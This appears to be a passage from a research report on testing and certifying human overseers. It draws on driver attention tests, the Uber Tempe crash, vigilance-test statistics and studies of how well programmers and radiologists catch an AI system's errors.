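Radiologists' tests measure how well they find cancers. Train drivers in Europe, and bus and taxi drivers in Germany, must pass an attention test before they get a licence. Test drivers of automated cars do a job much closer to AI oversight, but the company behind the best-documented failure did not include an attention test in its published entry requirements.

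### What the law requires

The European Union's *Directive 2007/59/EC* (2007) sets minimum conditions for a train driver's licence. An approved doctor conducts or supervises a medical examination, which must cover attention, concentration, memory, perception, reasoning and reaction time. A psychologist or doctor also checks that the applicant has no psychological deficiency likely to interfere with safe driving.

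The directive names the Ishihara plates as a suitable test of colour vision, sets a figure for visual acuity and gives hearing limits in decibels, but it specifies neither a test nor a pass mark for attention. Guidelines for psychologists, available from psy.it, address the choice of tests, the required level and how long a result stays valid.

A licence lasts ten years if the driver passes periodic checks. Drivers must have a medical examination at least every three years until the age of 55 and every year after that, but these examinations need not include the cognitive tests. Drivers must also have their psychological fitness rechecked, but the directive does not specify how often. A country can therefore meet the European minimum while letting many years pass between attention tests.

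Germany's rules for bus and taxi drivers are more specific. Kreis Ahrweiler's *Eignungsuntersuchungen für Bewerber und Inhaber der Klassen C, C1, D, D1* (2021) lists five abilities to be tested: resilience under load, orientation, concentration, attention and reaction. An occupational physician or an officially recognised assessment centre certifies the result, and an independent body must have confirmed that the tests are suitable. Lorry drivers need only a medical examination.

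From the age of 50, bus drivers repeat the tests when they renew their licence, and taxi drivers do so from 60. Permits to carry passengers last five years, according to NAH.SH (2016), a public transport body in northern Germany. Someone who qualifies as a taxi driver at 25 could therefore keep renewing the permit for 35 years without another routine attention test.

The five abilities also overlap. In *Testverfahren zur psychometrischen Leistungsprüfung der Fahreignung*, a review of the tests for Germany's federal road research institute, Poschadel, Falkenstein and colleagues (2009) found the legal terms vague and partly redundant. They matched "resilience under load" to sustained attention because the official guidelines describe people who lack this resilience as making mistakes under stress or after prolonged strain. The guidelines also describe drivers with poor "attention" as missing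 new information after a monotonous stretch, which is close to the problem of an AI overseer. But no rule specified which tests examiners should use for either weakness.

### What applicants do in the tests

One widely used computer battery is the Expertensystem Verkehr ("expert system for traffic"). It includes the Determination Test, in which applicants press buttons to match coloured circles on a screen, keys to match high and low tones, and two foot pedals to match other marks. The adaptive version sets the pace by the applicant's own recent reactions, so fast and slow people both work near their limit. The score is the number of correct responses.

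In another part, called Cognitrone, the applicant compares an abstract figure with four others and decides whether it is identical to any of them. The score is the average time the applicant takes to correctly reject a figure that has no match.

Both tests keep the applicant constantly busy, whereas an overseer may wait an hour for anything to happen. The rules allowed examiners to choose a test of sustained attention from the same family but did not require it.

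### How well the tests predict driving

Poschadel and colleagues found 167 articles relevant to assessing fitness to drive, but only 19 of them dealt with a practical driving test.

| Test | People tested | Result against a road test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertensystem Verkehr | 222 people in Vienna and Bad Tölz | Cleared 73% of drivers rated safe and 14% of those rated unsafe |
| ART 2020, a rival battery | 123 people in Vienna | Explained 67% of the variation in driving errors |
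| Useful Field of View (how much a person takes in at a glance) | 104 stroke patients | Correlation of .38 |
| The same test | 68 stroke patients | No relationship |
| Rey–Osterrieth figure (copying a complex drawing) | 104 stroke patients | Correlation of .48 |
| The same test | 68 stroke patients | Correlation of .19, not significant |
| d2 | Drivers in two German studies | No predictive value |

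The result for the Expertensystem Verkehr looks useful, but the percentages come from a sample in which 88 of the 222 drivers, or 40 percent, did poorly on the road. Unsafe drivers are surely rarer among people applying to drive a bus. If 100 of 1,000 applicants were unsafe, the battery would clear 14 of them and 658 of the 900 safe drivers. Of the 328 people it did not clear, 242 would be safe. That might be acceptable if they got a second examination, but not if they lost their livelihood.

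In that study, Sommer and colleagues used a neural network to combine the scores. Like the US Navy's formula for choosing sonar operators, the network may do worse on new people. The same concern applies to the 67 percent that Bukasa and colleagues reported for ART 2020, which is about twice what the Vigilant Warrior battery achieved. If researchers fed 20 useless scores into a regression on 123 people, the scores would "explain" about 16 percent of the variation by chance. The ART 2020 study also didn't report how many safe drivers the tests would fail or how many unsafe drivers they would pass, which an examiner needs to know.

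The two stroke studies, both by Akinwuntan and colleagues, show how results can change when a study is repeated, even with similar patients and the same outcome measures. In the first study, the Rey–Osterrieth figure had the highest correlation of any test, but the highest of many correlations is usually partly due to chance. Stroke patients also differ far more in attention than healthy applicants do, so even the first study's results would probably overstate how well these tests distinguish between healthy drivers.

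The d2, the pencil-and-paper test with rows of letters, measures speed very consistently, but in these two studies it did not show who drove well.

The road test is also a limited yardstick, because it is a fairly short drive with an assessor in the car and so shows how people drive when they know someone is judging them. A driver whose attention drifts on an empty road at the end of a shift could still do very well on it.

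### Where the legal requirement outruns the evidence

At the time of the 2009 review, German law required tests to be standardised according to the state of science and validated for road safety. Poschadel and colleagues found that many of the tests in use fell short. These tests had weak norms and poor documentation, and a few lacked essential information. They called for an independent scientific panel to review the tests regularly. A later rule partly meets this request by requiring an independent body to confirm a test's suitability, although the reliability of that confirmation depends on the quality of the studies supporting the test.

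They also wanted to replace percentile ranks, which only compare applicants with other people, with fixed standards based on what safe driving requires. But in *Entziehung der Fahrerlaubnis wegen Beeinträchtigungen der psychischen Leistungsfähigkeit* (2023), the Bavarian administrative court (VGH München) still described percentile ranks with cut-offs as the usual method. The court added that a driver who scores below a cut-off may still be fit if the low score was due only to the situation at the time of the test. This sensibly allows for a bad day, but by the same reasoning an unfit driver may pass on an unusually good day, and applicants won't contest a pass.

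The evidence supports using these tests to find people with serious impairments, such as some of those recovering from a stroke. A pass at 25 does not prove that a healthy driver will stay attentive until 50 or 60. None of the studies above followed drivers for nearly that long, so the intervals between tests appear to be based on age and administrative convenience.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One person sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

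| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 3.9 | Still predicts that she is not in the car's path | Could have seen her, had she been watching |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but holds back braking for a second | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
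| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |

The engineers had designed the system to leave emergencies like this one to the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

The test driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

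Little in the Uber test driver's record would have warned an employer. The investigators ruled out fatigue, intoxication and lack of experience. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand, and had won a performance award a few months earlier. Uber based the award on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could judge without checking whether she watched the road.

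Uber's entry requirements for operators were a minimum age, one to three years of driving experience and limits on past traffic violations. Recruits then trained for at least three weeks, including practice in avoiding motorised dummies on a closed course, and took a written test and a driving test. Uber told operators to hold their hands just over the wheel and a foot over the brake, partly so that they would stay vigilant.

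An attention test at hiring might not have helped, because this operator was looking at something else. Such tests measure whether people can pay attention when asked to, so even someone who scores in the top tenth on the Determination Test could still watch television at work.

### How Uber supervised its operators

The NTSB put much of the blame on Uber. The company had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, after a tablet had made the recording simpler. This removed a second person who could have helped watch the road and would have noticed the television show.

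Each car already had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, though the true number was probably higher because there were so few checks. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings.

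A supervisor who checked ten randomly chosen moments from her last drive would have had about a 98 percent chance of catching her looking down at least once. By contrast, measuring a baggage screener's hit rate well takes months of inserted images, because a screener can look attentive and still miss things.

Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Leaving it on would therefore have made the outcome depend much less on one person's attention.

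### What companies do now

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car. New recruits had to complete at least 30 hours of instruction and evaluation, including material on distraction and fatigue, and everyone had to recertify each year. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. If the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The changes listed by the NTSB do not include an attention test for applicants.

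Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that volunteers in Google's early automated-car trials often became distracted or showed signs of fatigue, even though the company had told them to pay attention. Waymo, Google's sister company, concluded that the safest course was to build cars that need no human supervisor, but it kept trained operators for testing.

*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022) proposes a system of prevention, monitoring and mitigation for those operators. The company thus plans for operators to become tired and tries to detect it when they do, instead of relying on hiring people who won't. According to the paper, the approach draws on research and on experience inside and outside the company. However, it is one developer's proposal for its own staff, and it deals with fatigue, which was not a factor in Tempe.

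### One test or continuous monitoring

A camera in the car records what an operator does during a drive, including things that no applicant would do in an examination. In the Tempe case, an alarm set to detect glances away from the road of three seconds or more would have gone off seven times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. The 26.5-second glance came more than 23 minutes before the crash, so a supervisor who received an immediate report could have ended the drive.

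But the same alarm might not have prevented the crash on its own. The operator last looked down about six seconds before impact, so the alarm would have sounded with three seconds left. To stop in time, the car needed full braking by about two seconds before impact. She would have had one second to look up, understand the scene and brake hard. Monitoring would mainly have helped earlier, by changing her behaviour or getting her removed as operator.

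There is also little direct evidence that monitoring reduces crashes. The NTSB concluded only that Uber's new cameras and second operators began to address the problem. Uber introduced them along with better software and emergency braking, and restarted testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. Even a perfect safety record then would not show how much the cameras had helped.

Cameras also record only where people look, not what they are thinking about. A gaze alarm would have missed any of the daydreaming Boeing 747 pilots who were looking in the right place. It would reveal even less about someone reviewing an AI system's written answers, because people can run their eyes over a paragraph without taking it in.

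For a job like the one in Tempe, monitoring is still a better choice than an attention test before hiring, provided that someone acts on the reports. Cameras alone are not enough, since Uber already had them. A test is a reasonable addition where a serious impairment would be dangerous, but it cannot replace supervision. The European train directive likewise requires employers to monitor their licensed drivers and to act immediately if the results raise doubts about a driver's competence.

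## What a pass on a vigilance test can guarantee

The European train directive requires attention testing but sets no pass mark. If a regulator wanted to set one for overseers of AI, so that every certificate holder could be relied on to catch at least 95 percent of errors, it could use probability theory to calculate how many errors the test would have to contain.

### Fifty-nine catches in a row

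Someone whose true detection rate is exactly 95 percent has a 0.95 chance of catching each error. The chance of catching 58 in a row is 0.95 to the power of 58, or 5.1 percent, and for 59 it is 4.8 percent. Anyone with a lower rate has an even smaller chance. A candidate who catches 59 out of 59 has therefore shown a detection rate of at least 95 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The general formula, rounded up to a whole number, is:

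errors needed = ln(0.05) / ln(required detection rate)

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the acceptable miss rate. For a miss rate of 1 percent that gives 300, and the exact answer is 299.

If the examiner permits one miss, the test has to be longer, because a mediocre candidate now has more ways to pass by luck.

| Detection rate to be shown | Errors needed, no miss permitted | Errors needed, one miss permitted |
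|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The longer test is fairer to good candidates. Someone who catches 99 percent of errors has only a 55 percent chance of catching all 59 in the shorter test, but a 76 percent chance of missing no more than one of 93 in the longer one. Retakes weaken the guarantee. A candidate who catches exactly 95 percent of errors has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 59-error test on a single attempt, but a 22 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

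The 95 percent confidence limits the chance that an unfit candidate passes, but it does not mean that 95 percent of certificate holders are fit. If 1,000 people with a true rate of 93 percent took the 59-error test, about 14 would pass, and all 14 would be below the standard.

Engineers already use this reasoning for people who look for cracks in aircraft and spacecraft. According to Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size*, the usual standard is 95 percent confidence that an inspector detects at least 90 percent of flaws. NASA's standard demonstration requires 29 flawed specimens, the same number as in the table. An inspector who meets this standard may still miss one flaw in ten. *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that a single inspection therefore contributes only a factor of ten towards meeting the US regulatory limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure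 per flight hour. An overseer certified at a 95 percent detection rate would contribute a factor of 20. Showing a factor of 1,000 at the same confidence would take 2,995 catches without a miss.

The result applies only to flaws like those in the test. According to the engineering handbook hosted by AFGROW, inspectors demonstrate detection at a given crack size by examining only cracks of that size. Similarly, a candidate who catches 59 glaring errors in an AI system's output has not shown that they can catch subtle ones. The test must also include outputs without errors so that the examiner can count false alarms.

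Certificates based on easier requirements can be weak evidence of performance. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, reports that the first-attempt pass rate of experienced, certified inspectors is rarely above 50 percent on tests that simulate their field work. EPRI concludes that the industry should train and test inspectors differently, which is probably right. But a strict test also fails many good inspectors, so the low pass rate does not show that half of them are incompetent.

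### What an employer gains by hiring the top scorers

For screening, the people hired only need to be better on average than the people turned away. The expected gain is:

gain in job performance = predictive validity × average test score of those hired

Both the gain and the scores are measured in standard deviations from the mean applicant. The formula includes validity because a high test score partly reflects luck and abilities that the job doesn't use. If validity is .50, applicants who score two standard deviations above the mean on the test will, on average, perform one standard deviation above the mean at work.

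When scores follow a bell curve, the top quarter of applicants score an average of 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring them raises expected job performance by 0.13 standard deviations if the test's validity (its correlation with job performance) is .10, and by 0.64 if it is .50.

| Applicants hired | Average test score | Gain at validity .10 | Gain at validity .30 | Gain at validity .50 |
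|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

A good test with few applicants can therefore be less useful than a mediocre test with many. The formula assumes that the top scorers accept the job. It also requires the test's validity among the employer's own applicants, which may differ from a published figure because of range restriction or coaching.

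### Errors at the cut-off

A test can raise average performance and still lead to many wrong decisions about individuals. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 applicants would be poor overseers, and that test scores correlate .40 with performance at work, about the same as the correlation between the X-ray test and baggage screeners' results. The table shows what happens if the employer rejects the lowest 200, 500 or 750 scorers.

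| Applicants rejected | Poor, rightly rejected | Poor, wrongly accepted | Adequate, wrongly rejected | Adequate, rightly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76 | 124 | 124 | 676 |
| 500 | 145 | 55 | 355 | 445 |
| 750 | 181 | 19 | 569 | 231 |

Without the test, 20 percent of those hired would be poor overseers. The lenient cut-off lowers this to 15.5 percent and the strictest to 7.6 percent, but the strictest also turns away 569 people who would have done the job adequately.

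Any cut-off will pass some poor candidates or reject some adequate ones, so the choice depends on how much harm each error does. Rejecting 500 candidates instead of 200 removes another 69 poor candidates and 231 adequate ones. That is worthwhile only if hiring one poor overseer does more harm than turning away about three adequate ones. The stricter cut-off is probably worthwhile where one missed error could kill someone, but it may not be for a job with few applicants and a second reviewer.

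### When errors become rare

A test with 59 errors is practical only if errors are common in it. If one output in 100 were faulty, as might happen at work, the candidate would have to review about 5,900 outputs, which would take 98 hours at one a minute. Examiners therefore fill their tests with errors, and people behave differently when errors are common.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the target-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40 percent or more of the targets when at most one item in ten contains one.

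Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the most relevant experiment with working professionals, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. They inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, under fictitious names, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1 percent of the women whose images the radiologists read had cancer. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session of about three hours.

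| | At work, about 1% cancers | In the laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c), calculated from these rates | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers at work. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible. An employer who had seen only the laboratory result would have expected radiologists to miss 12 percent of cancers, less than half the actual 30 percent.

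The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their answers would not lead to a biopsy for any patient. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in performance, since radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients. But people can concentrate unusually well for three hours when they know that someone will score them. Test results overstate performance at work under either explanation, so it hardly matters to a certifying body which one is right.

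Experiments that vary only prevalence show more clearly how it affects performance. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The comparisons were between searches in which targets appeared in about half of the images and searches in which they appeared in 30 percent or fewer, usually 2 to 5 percent. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly in either respect.

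The size of the criterion shift is uncertain. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, perhaps because studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons, though they argue convincingly that missing studies would be unlikely to reverse the result. A more important limitation for AI oversight is that very few experiments used a prevalence below 1 percent. The shift grew with the difference in prevalence, so it could be larger still in people overseeing an AI system that errs once in 1,000 outputs.

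A stricter criterion can also mean that people stop looking sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and another for how long they search before giving up. Eye-tracking in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second threshold, since searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

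In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy, since people made few errors overall. If so, overseers might catch an obvious error in an AI system's output, however rare such errors are.

### How people learn that errors are rare

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an hour-long test that 71 professional screeners took twice, once with threats in half the bags and once in one bag in eight. They caught fewer threats and raised fewer false alarms when threats were rarer. Although the researchers had told them how common threats would be, their criterion for reporting a threat kept changing over the first 20 minutes before settling. A ten-minute test would therefore have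 missed part of the effect, even with a realistic share of threats.

Feedback speeds up this learning. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), medical professionals and novices judged whether white blood cells were abnormal. Partway through, the share of abnormal cells fell from 50 to 20 percent without the participants being told. When told after each cell whether they were right, both groups became stricter about calling cells abnormal, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. Caruso and colleagues likewise found larger shifts in studies that gave feedback after every item.

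Overseers of AI often get little feedback, but most know that their system is usually right. Lyu and colleagues point out that people who already know that targets are rare become stricter even without feedback. This strictness can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Novices who had become strict while receiving feedback stayed strict in the next block, where half the cells were abnormal again and the feedback had stopped.

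Prevalence mainly affects the criterion, so a test with many errors can still measure skill if the examiner scores sensitivity rather than the detection rate. Suppose a candidate catches 95 percent of the errors in such a test and objects to 10 percent of the sound outputs, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9. If the candidate's criterion became stricter at work by 0.44, as the radiologists' did, the detection rate would fall to 89 percent with no loss of skill, so the examiner could certify the d′ but not the 95 percent detection rate.

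Even d′ needs care, because its formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for faulty and sound items, whereas threats in baggage vary more than harmless bags do. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 screeners inspected bags normally and then again under instructions to reject more readily. Their d′ fell, although their skill had not changed. An alternative measure, which gives false alarms only 0.6 times as much weight as hits, stayed the same. Sterchi and colleagues recommend always calculating a measure of this kind alongside d′. Otherwise, a screener could miss a fixed pass mark on d′ merely by rejecting bags more readily.

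### Best effort and ordinary effort

People usually try harder during a test than at work. The test driver in Tempe, for example, could probably have watched the road attentively with an examiner present.

Even a perfect test of ability can't fully predict performance if performance also depends on effort. Suppose that ability accounts for half of the true variance in detection at work, and unrelated differences in effort account for the other half. A flawless ability test would then correlate with performance at √0.5, or about .71. If the test had a reliability of .70, the correlation would drop to .71 × √0.70, or about .59.

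The remedy is to measure people when they cannot tell which items are tests. The baggage screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew that the airport monitored them by projecting fake threats into X-ray images of bags, but not which images would contain one, so they had to look properly at every bag to do well. This works only if the planted items look real. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use the method they developed for routine audits, although inventing patient records and keeping the test cases out of official reports took considerable effort.

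### How long a pass stays true

A pass describes the person on the day of the test, and how long it stays accurate depends on the quality tested. Alertness can fall sharply within one night shift, as it did among the student pilots who went without sleep, so a certificate of alertness would have to expire within hours. Skill at recognising errors probably changes more slowly, over months or years.

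For slow changes, the renewal interval depends on how far the person was above the required standard and how quickly the skill changes. Suppose the job requires a detection rate of 90 percent and the candidate has shown 95 percent by catching 59 errors in a row. The margin is 5 percentage points. If skill declines steadily, the certificate should last:

interval = margin / loss per year

Skill may instead drift up in some people and down in others. Random changes partly cancel out, so their spread grows with the square root of time. After *t* years, a yearly drift with a standard deviation of *s* has grown to *s* × √t. In a bell curve, 5 percent of people fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. To keep the share who lose more than the margin down to 5 percent, the interval should be:

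interval = (margin / (1.645 × s))²

| Loss per year, or yearly standard deviation of drift | Interval for steady loss | Interval for random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 years | 9 years |
| 2 points | 2.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 4 points | 15 months | 7 months |
| 8 points | 7.5 months | 7 or 8 weeks |

Doubling the speed of the steady loss halves the interval, while doubling the speed of random drift cuts it to a quarter. The test result and the drift each carry a 5 percent risk, so the combined confidence is about 90 percent.

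Nobody appears to have measured these rates of change for overseers of AI. An employer could estimate them by retesting the same people after a few months with new items, since repeated items would make their skill seem to last longer than it does. A certificate should also expire early if the work changes, for example when a new AI model makes different kinds of mistakes.

Renewing certificates more often cannot correct for a lucky day on the first test. Students' scores on reaction tests two weeks apart had a correlation of .52, so a student who scored one standard deviation above average the first time could expect to score only about half a standard deviation above average the second time. An advantage that fades within two weeks is gone long before any renewal date, so spreading the original test over several days would help more than shortening the certificate's term from two years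 to one.

### Why a weak test can still pay

Most of these limits matter less if the employer uses the test only to choose between applicants. Suppose a company hires ten overseers from 40 applicants, using a test with a validity of only .10. Each overseer will see 200 real errors a year, and applicants' detection rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The expected gain in detection rate is 0.13 standard deviations, or about one percentage point. Each overseer would then catch about two more errors a year, and the team about 20 more. If a missed error costs $1,000, the test saves $20,000 a year, for a one-time cost of $2,000 at $50 per applicant. With a validity of .50, the team would catch about 100 more errors a year instead of 20.

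The same test would be useless as a certificate, because it gives almost no information about whether any one of the ten is good enough. It also loses its value if it replaces a better way of choosing, or if managers trust those who pass and check their work less.

The employer also has to know that the validity is .10 and not zero. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence would require test scores and job results for nearly 400 people, far more than most companies will ever hire as overseers. A small company would have to rely on validity studies from elsewhere, or use a test so similar to the job that scores very likely have some relationship with performance.

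## How people differ in catching the errors of AI systems

Every observer in Mackworth's experiment knew what a double jump looked like, so an observer who missed one had usually stopped paying attention. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work, by contrast, gets finished code, a diagnosis or a summary that looks reasonable, and has to work out what a correct one would contain. Most reviewers can set their own pace, as mammogram readers do, but a reviewer who doesn't know enough to recognise an error will miss it however alert they are.

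*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names two conditions for detecting an AI system's errors. The errors must be detectable, and the overseer must be able to identify them. A vigilance test measures only part of that ability.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 programmers who used an AI agent to write short Python functions. Each person did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, silently wrong on another and visibly wrong on the third. Silently wrong code passed the automated checks that everyone had to run, while visibly wrong code failed them and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had told the programmers that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not prove that the code was right.

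The programmers caught and fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second (one result is missing). Catch rates also varied widely by error. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people caught it. In a timetable task, the code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and only 1 of 12 people caught it.

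In most of the 43 misses, the programmer had done more than the required checks. Only 6 relied on those checks alone. About 23 also checked in a generic way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Another 5 tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, 5 ran a test that exposed the error but did not realise it, and 4 recognised the error but failed to fix it. Most of these programmers would have shown few problems on a test of whether people stay active and responsive.

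The improvement in the second round fits this picture. The programmers did some extra checking on about 92 percent of silent errors in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but the share they recognised rose from 31 to 54 percent. Between rounds they had seen their results, so they knew the agent could mislead them, and they had also had some practice. The experiment cannot separate the two effects. Either way, the same people would have fared quite differently against a fixed pass mark before and after a single round of feedback.

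Knowledge of Python seems to have helped. Self-described beginners caught 17 percent of silent errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. The rank correlation (ρ) between skill level and errors caught was .34, but the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about .6. Experience with AI agents was not linked to catching errors, so hiring reviewers because they use agents every day may not help.

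### Whether the same people caught both errors

Each programmer faced two silent errors, so the study offers a small test of whether catching them is a stable trait. Dissanayake and colleagues report that 16 people caught one and missed the other. The remaining counts below are a calculation from their totals, not a result they report. Thirty-five people have two outcomes. If 16 of them made one catch each, the other 12 of the 28 catches must have come from six people who caught both, which leaves 13 who caught neither. (The person with only one outcome must have missed it, because otherwise the other catches would add up to an odd number.)

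The table compares these counts with those expected if all the programmers were equally likely to catch an error, and with those expected if half were 40 percentage points more likely to catch one than the other half. Both calculations allow for the higher catch rate in the second round.

| | Caught both | Caught one | Caught neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual counts | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| Expected if all were equally good | 5.1 | 17.7 | 12.1 |
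| Expected with a gap of 40 points | 6.5 | 14.9 | 13.5 |

The actual counts are close to what chance would produce, and just as close to what a very large difference between people would produce. Catching the first error correlated with catching the second at about .11, but with 35 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.2 to .4. The errors also differed so much in difficulty that some people probably caught only one because the other was harder.

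If .11 is right, a test would need about 33 silent errors per person for its scores to reach a reliability of .80, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The programmers spent nearly eight minutes on each task with a silent error, so the test would take more than four hours even if it included no correct code.

The same figure casts some doubt on the link with Python skill. A score based on two errors would have a reliability of only about .2, so even a perfect measure of the underlying ability would correlate with that score at no more than about .44. A correlation of .34 is surprisingly close to that limit. Python knowledge may account for most of the stable difference between people, or one of the two correlations may be off by chance.

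Even testing people on 33 errors in one session would not show whether those who caught more are consistently better at it or only did better that day. Finding out would require retesting the same people on other days with new errors.

### What changed from task to task

Other results show that the same person reviews more carefully on some tasks than on others. After each task, the programmers rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the code. The 16 who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the task where they caught the error. Across the whole sample, people spent 10.8 minutes on the silent errors they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. Catching an error may itself explain some of these differences, since fixing it takes time and finding it makes people feel thorough.

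People's ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. People spent longer and ran more tests on the tasks where they felt more thorough than usual, but those who generally rated themselves highly were not measurably more thorough than their peers. Ratings of sleepiness have much the same limitation.

The programmers caught 12 of 24 silent errors (50 percent) that came immediately after the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 (9.1 percent) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful but that a single success undoes the effect, which would be a very fast form of automation complacency.

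That may be true, but the low figure comes from only six people. The explanation also doesn't fit the numbers very well. When the silent error came before the visible failure in a round, programmers caught it 39 percent of the time. If a failure raised alertness for a while, the catch rate should have risen above 39 percent and then returned to that level, but it dropped to 9 percent. The researchers call the result suggestive, and it is too early for a manager to plan around it.

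### Experience helps, but not always

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how an AI system can hide differences between reviewers. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The paper reports the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

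| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI system was right. When it was wrong, the experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the beginners to resist its suggestion, though they still made the wrong judgment more than half the time. An employer who tested them only on cases the system got right would have had no reason to prefer the experienced radiologists.

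*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller difference in the same direction. Incorrect AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 percent among radiography students and by 4.3 percent among qualified radiographers.

Experience can also make people ignore good advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 sets of skin images, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong for five of the sets. The dermatologists kept their own answer 86 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. The more experienced ones relied on the AI less in both situations. In signal detection terms, experience seems to have changed their criterion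 for overruling the AI more than their ability to tell good advice from bad. Dermatologists with up to five years' experience and those with more both gained about one percentage point of accuracy from the advice.

In a larger study, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what the function's output must satisfy. The programmers were right about 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, where 0 is guessing. Programming experience did not predict who was more accurate, nor did Python expertise, practice in writing assertions or use of AI tools.

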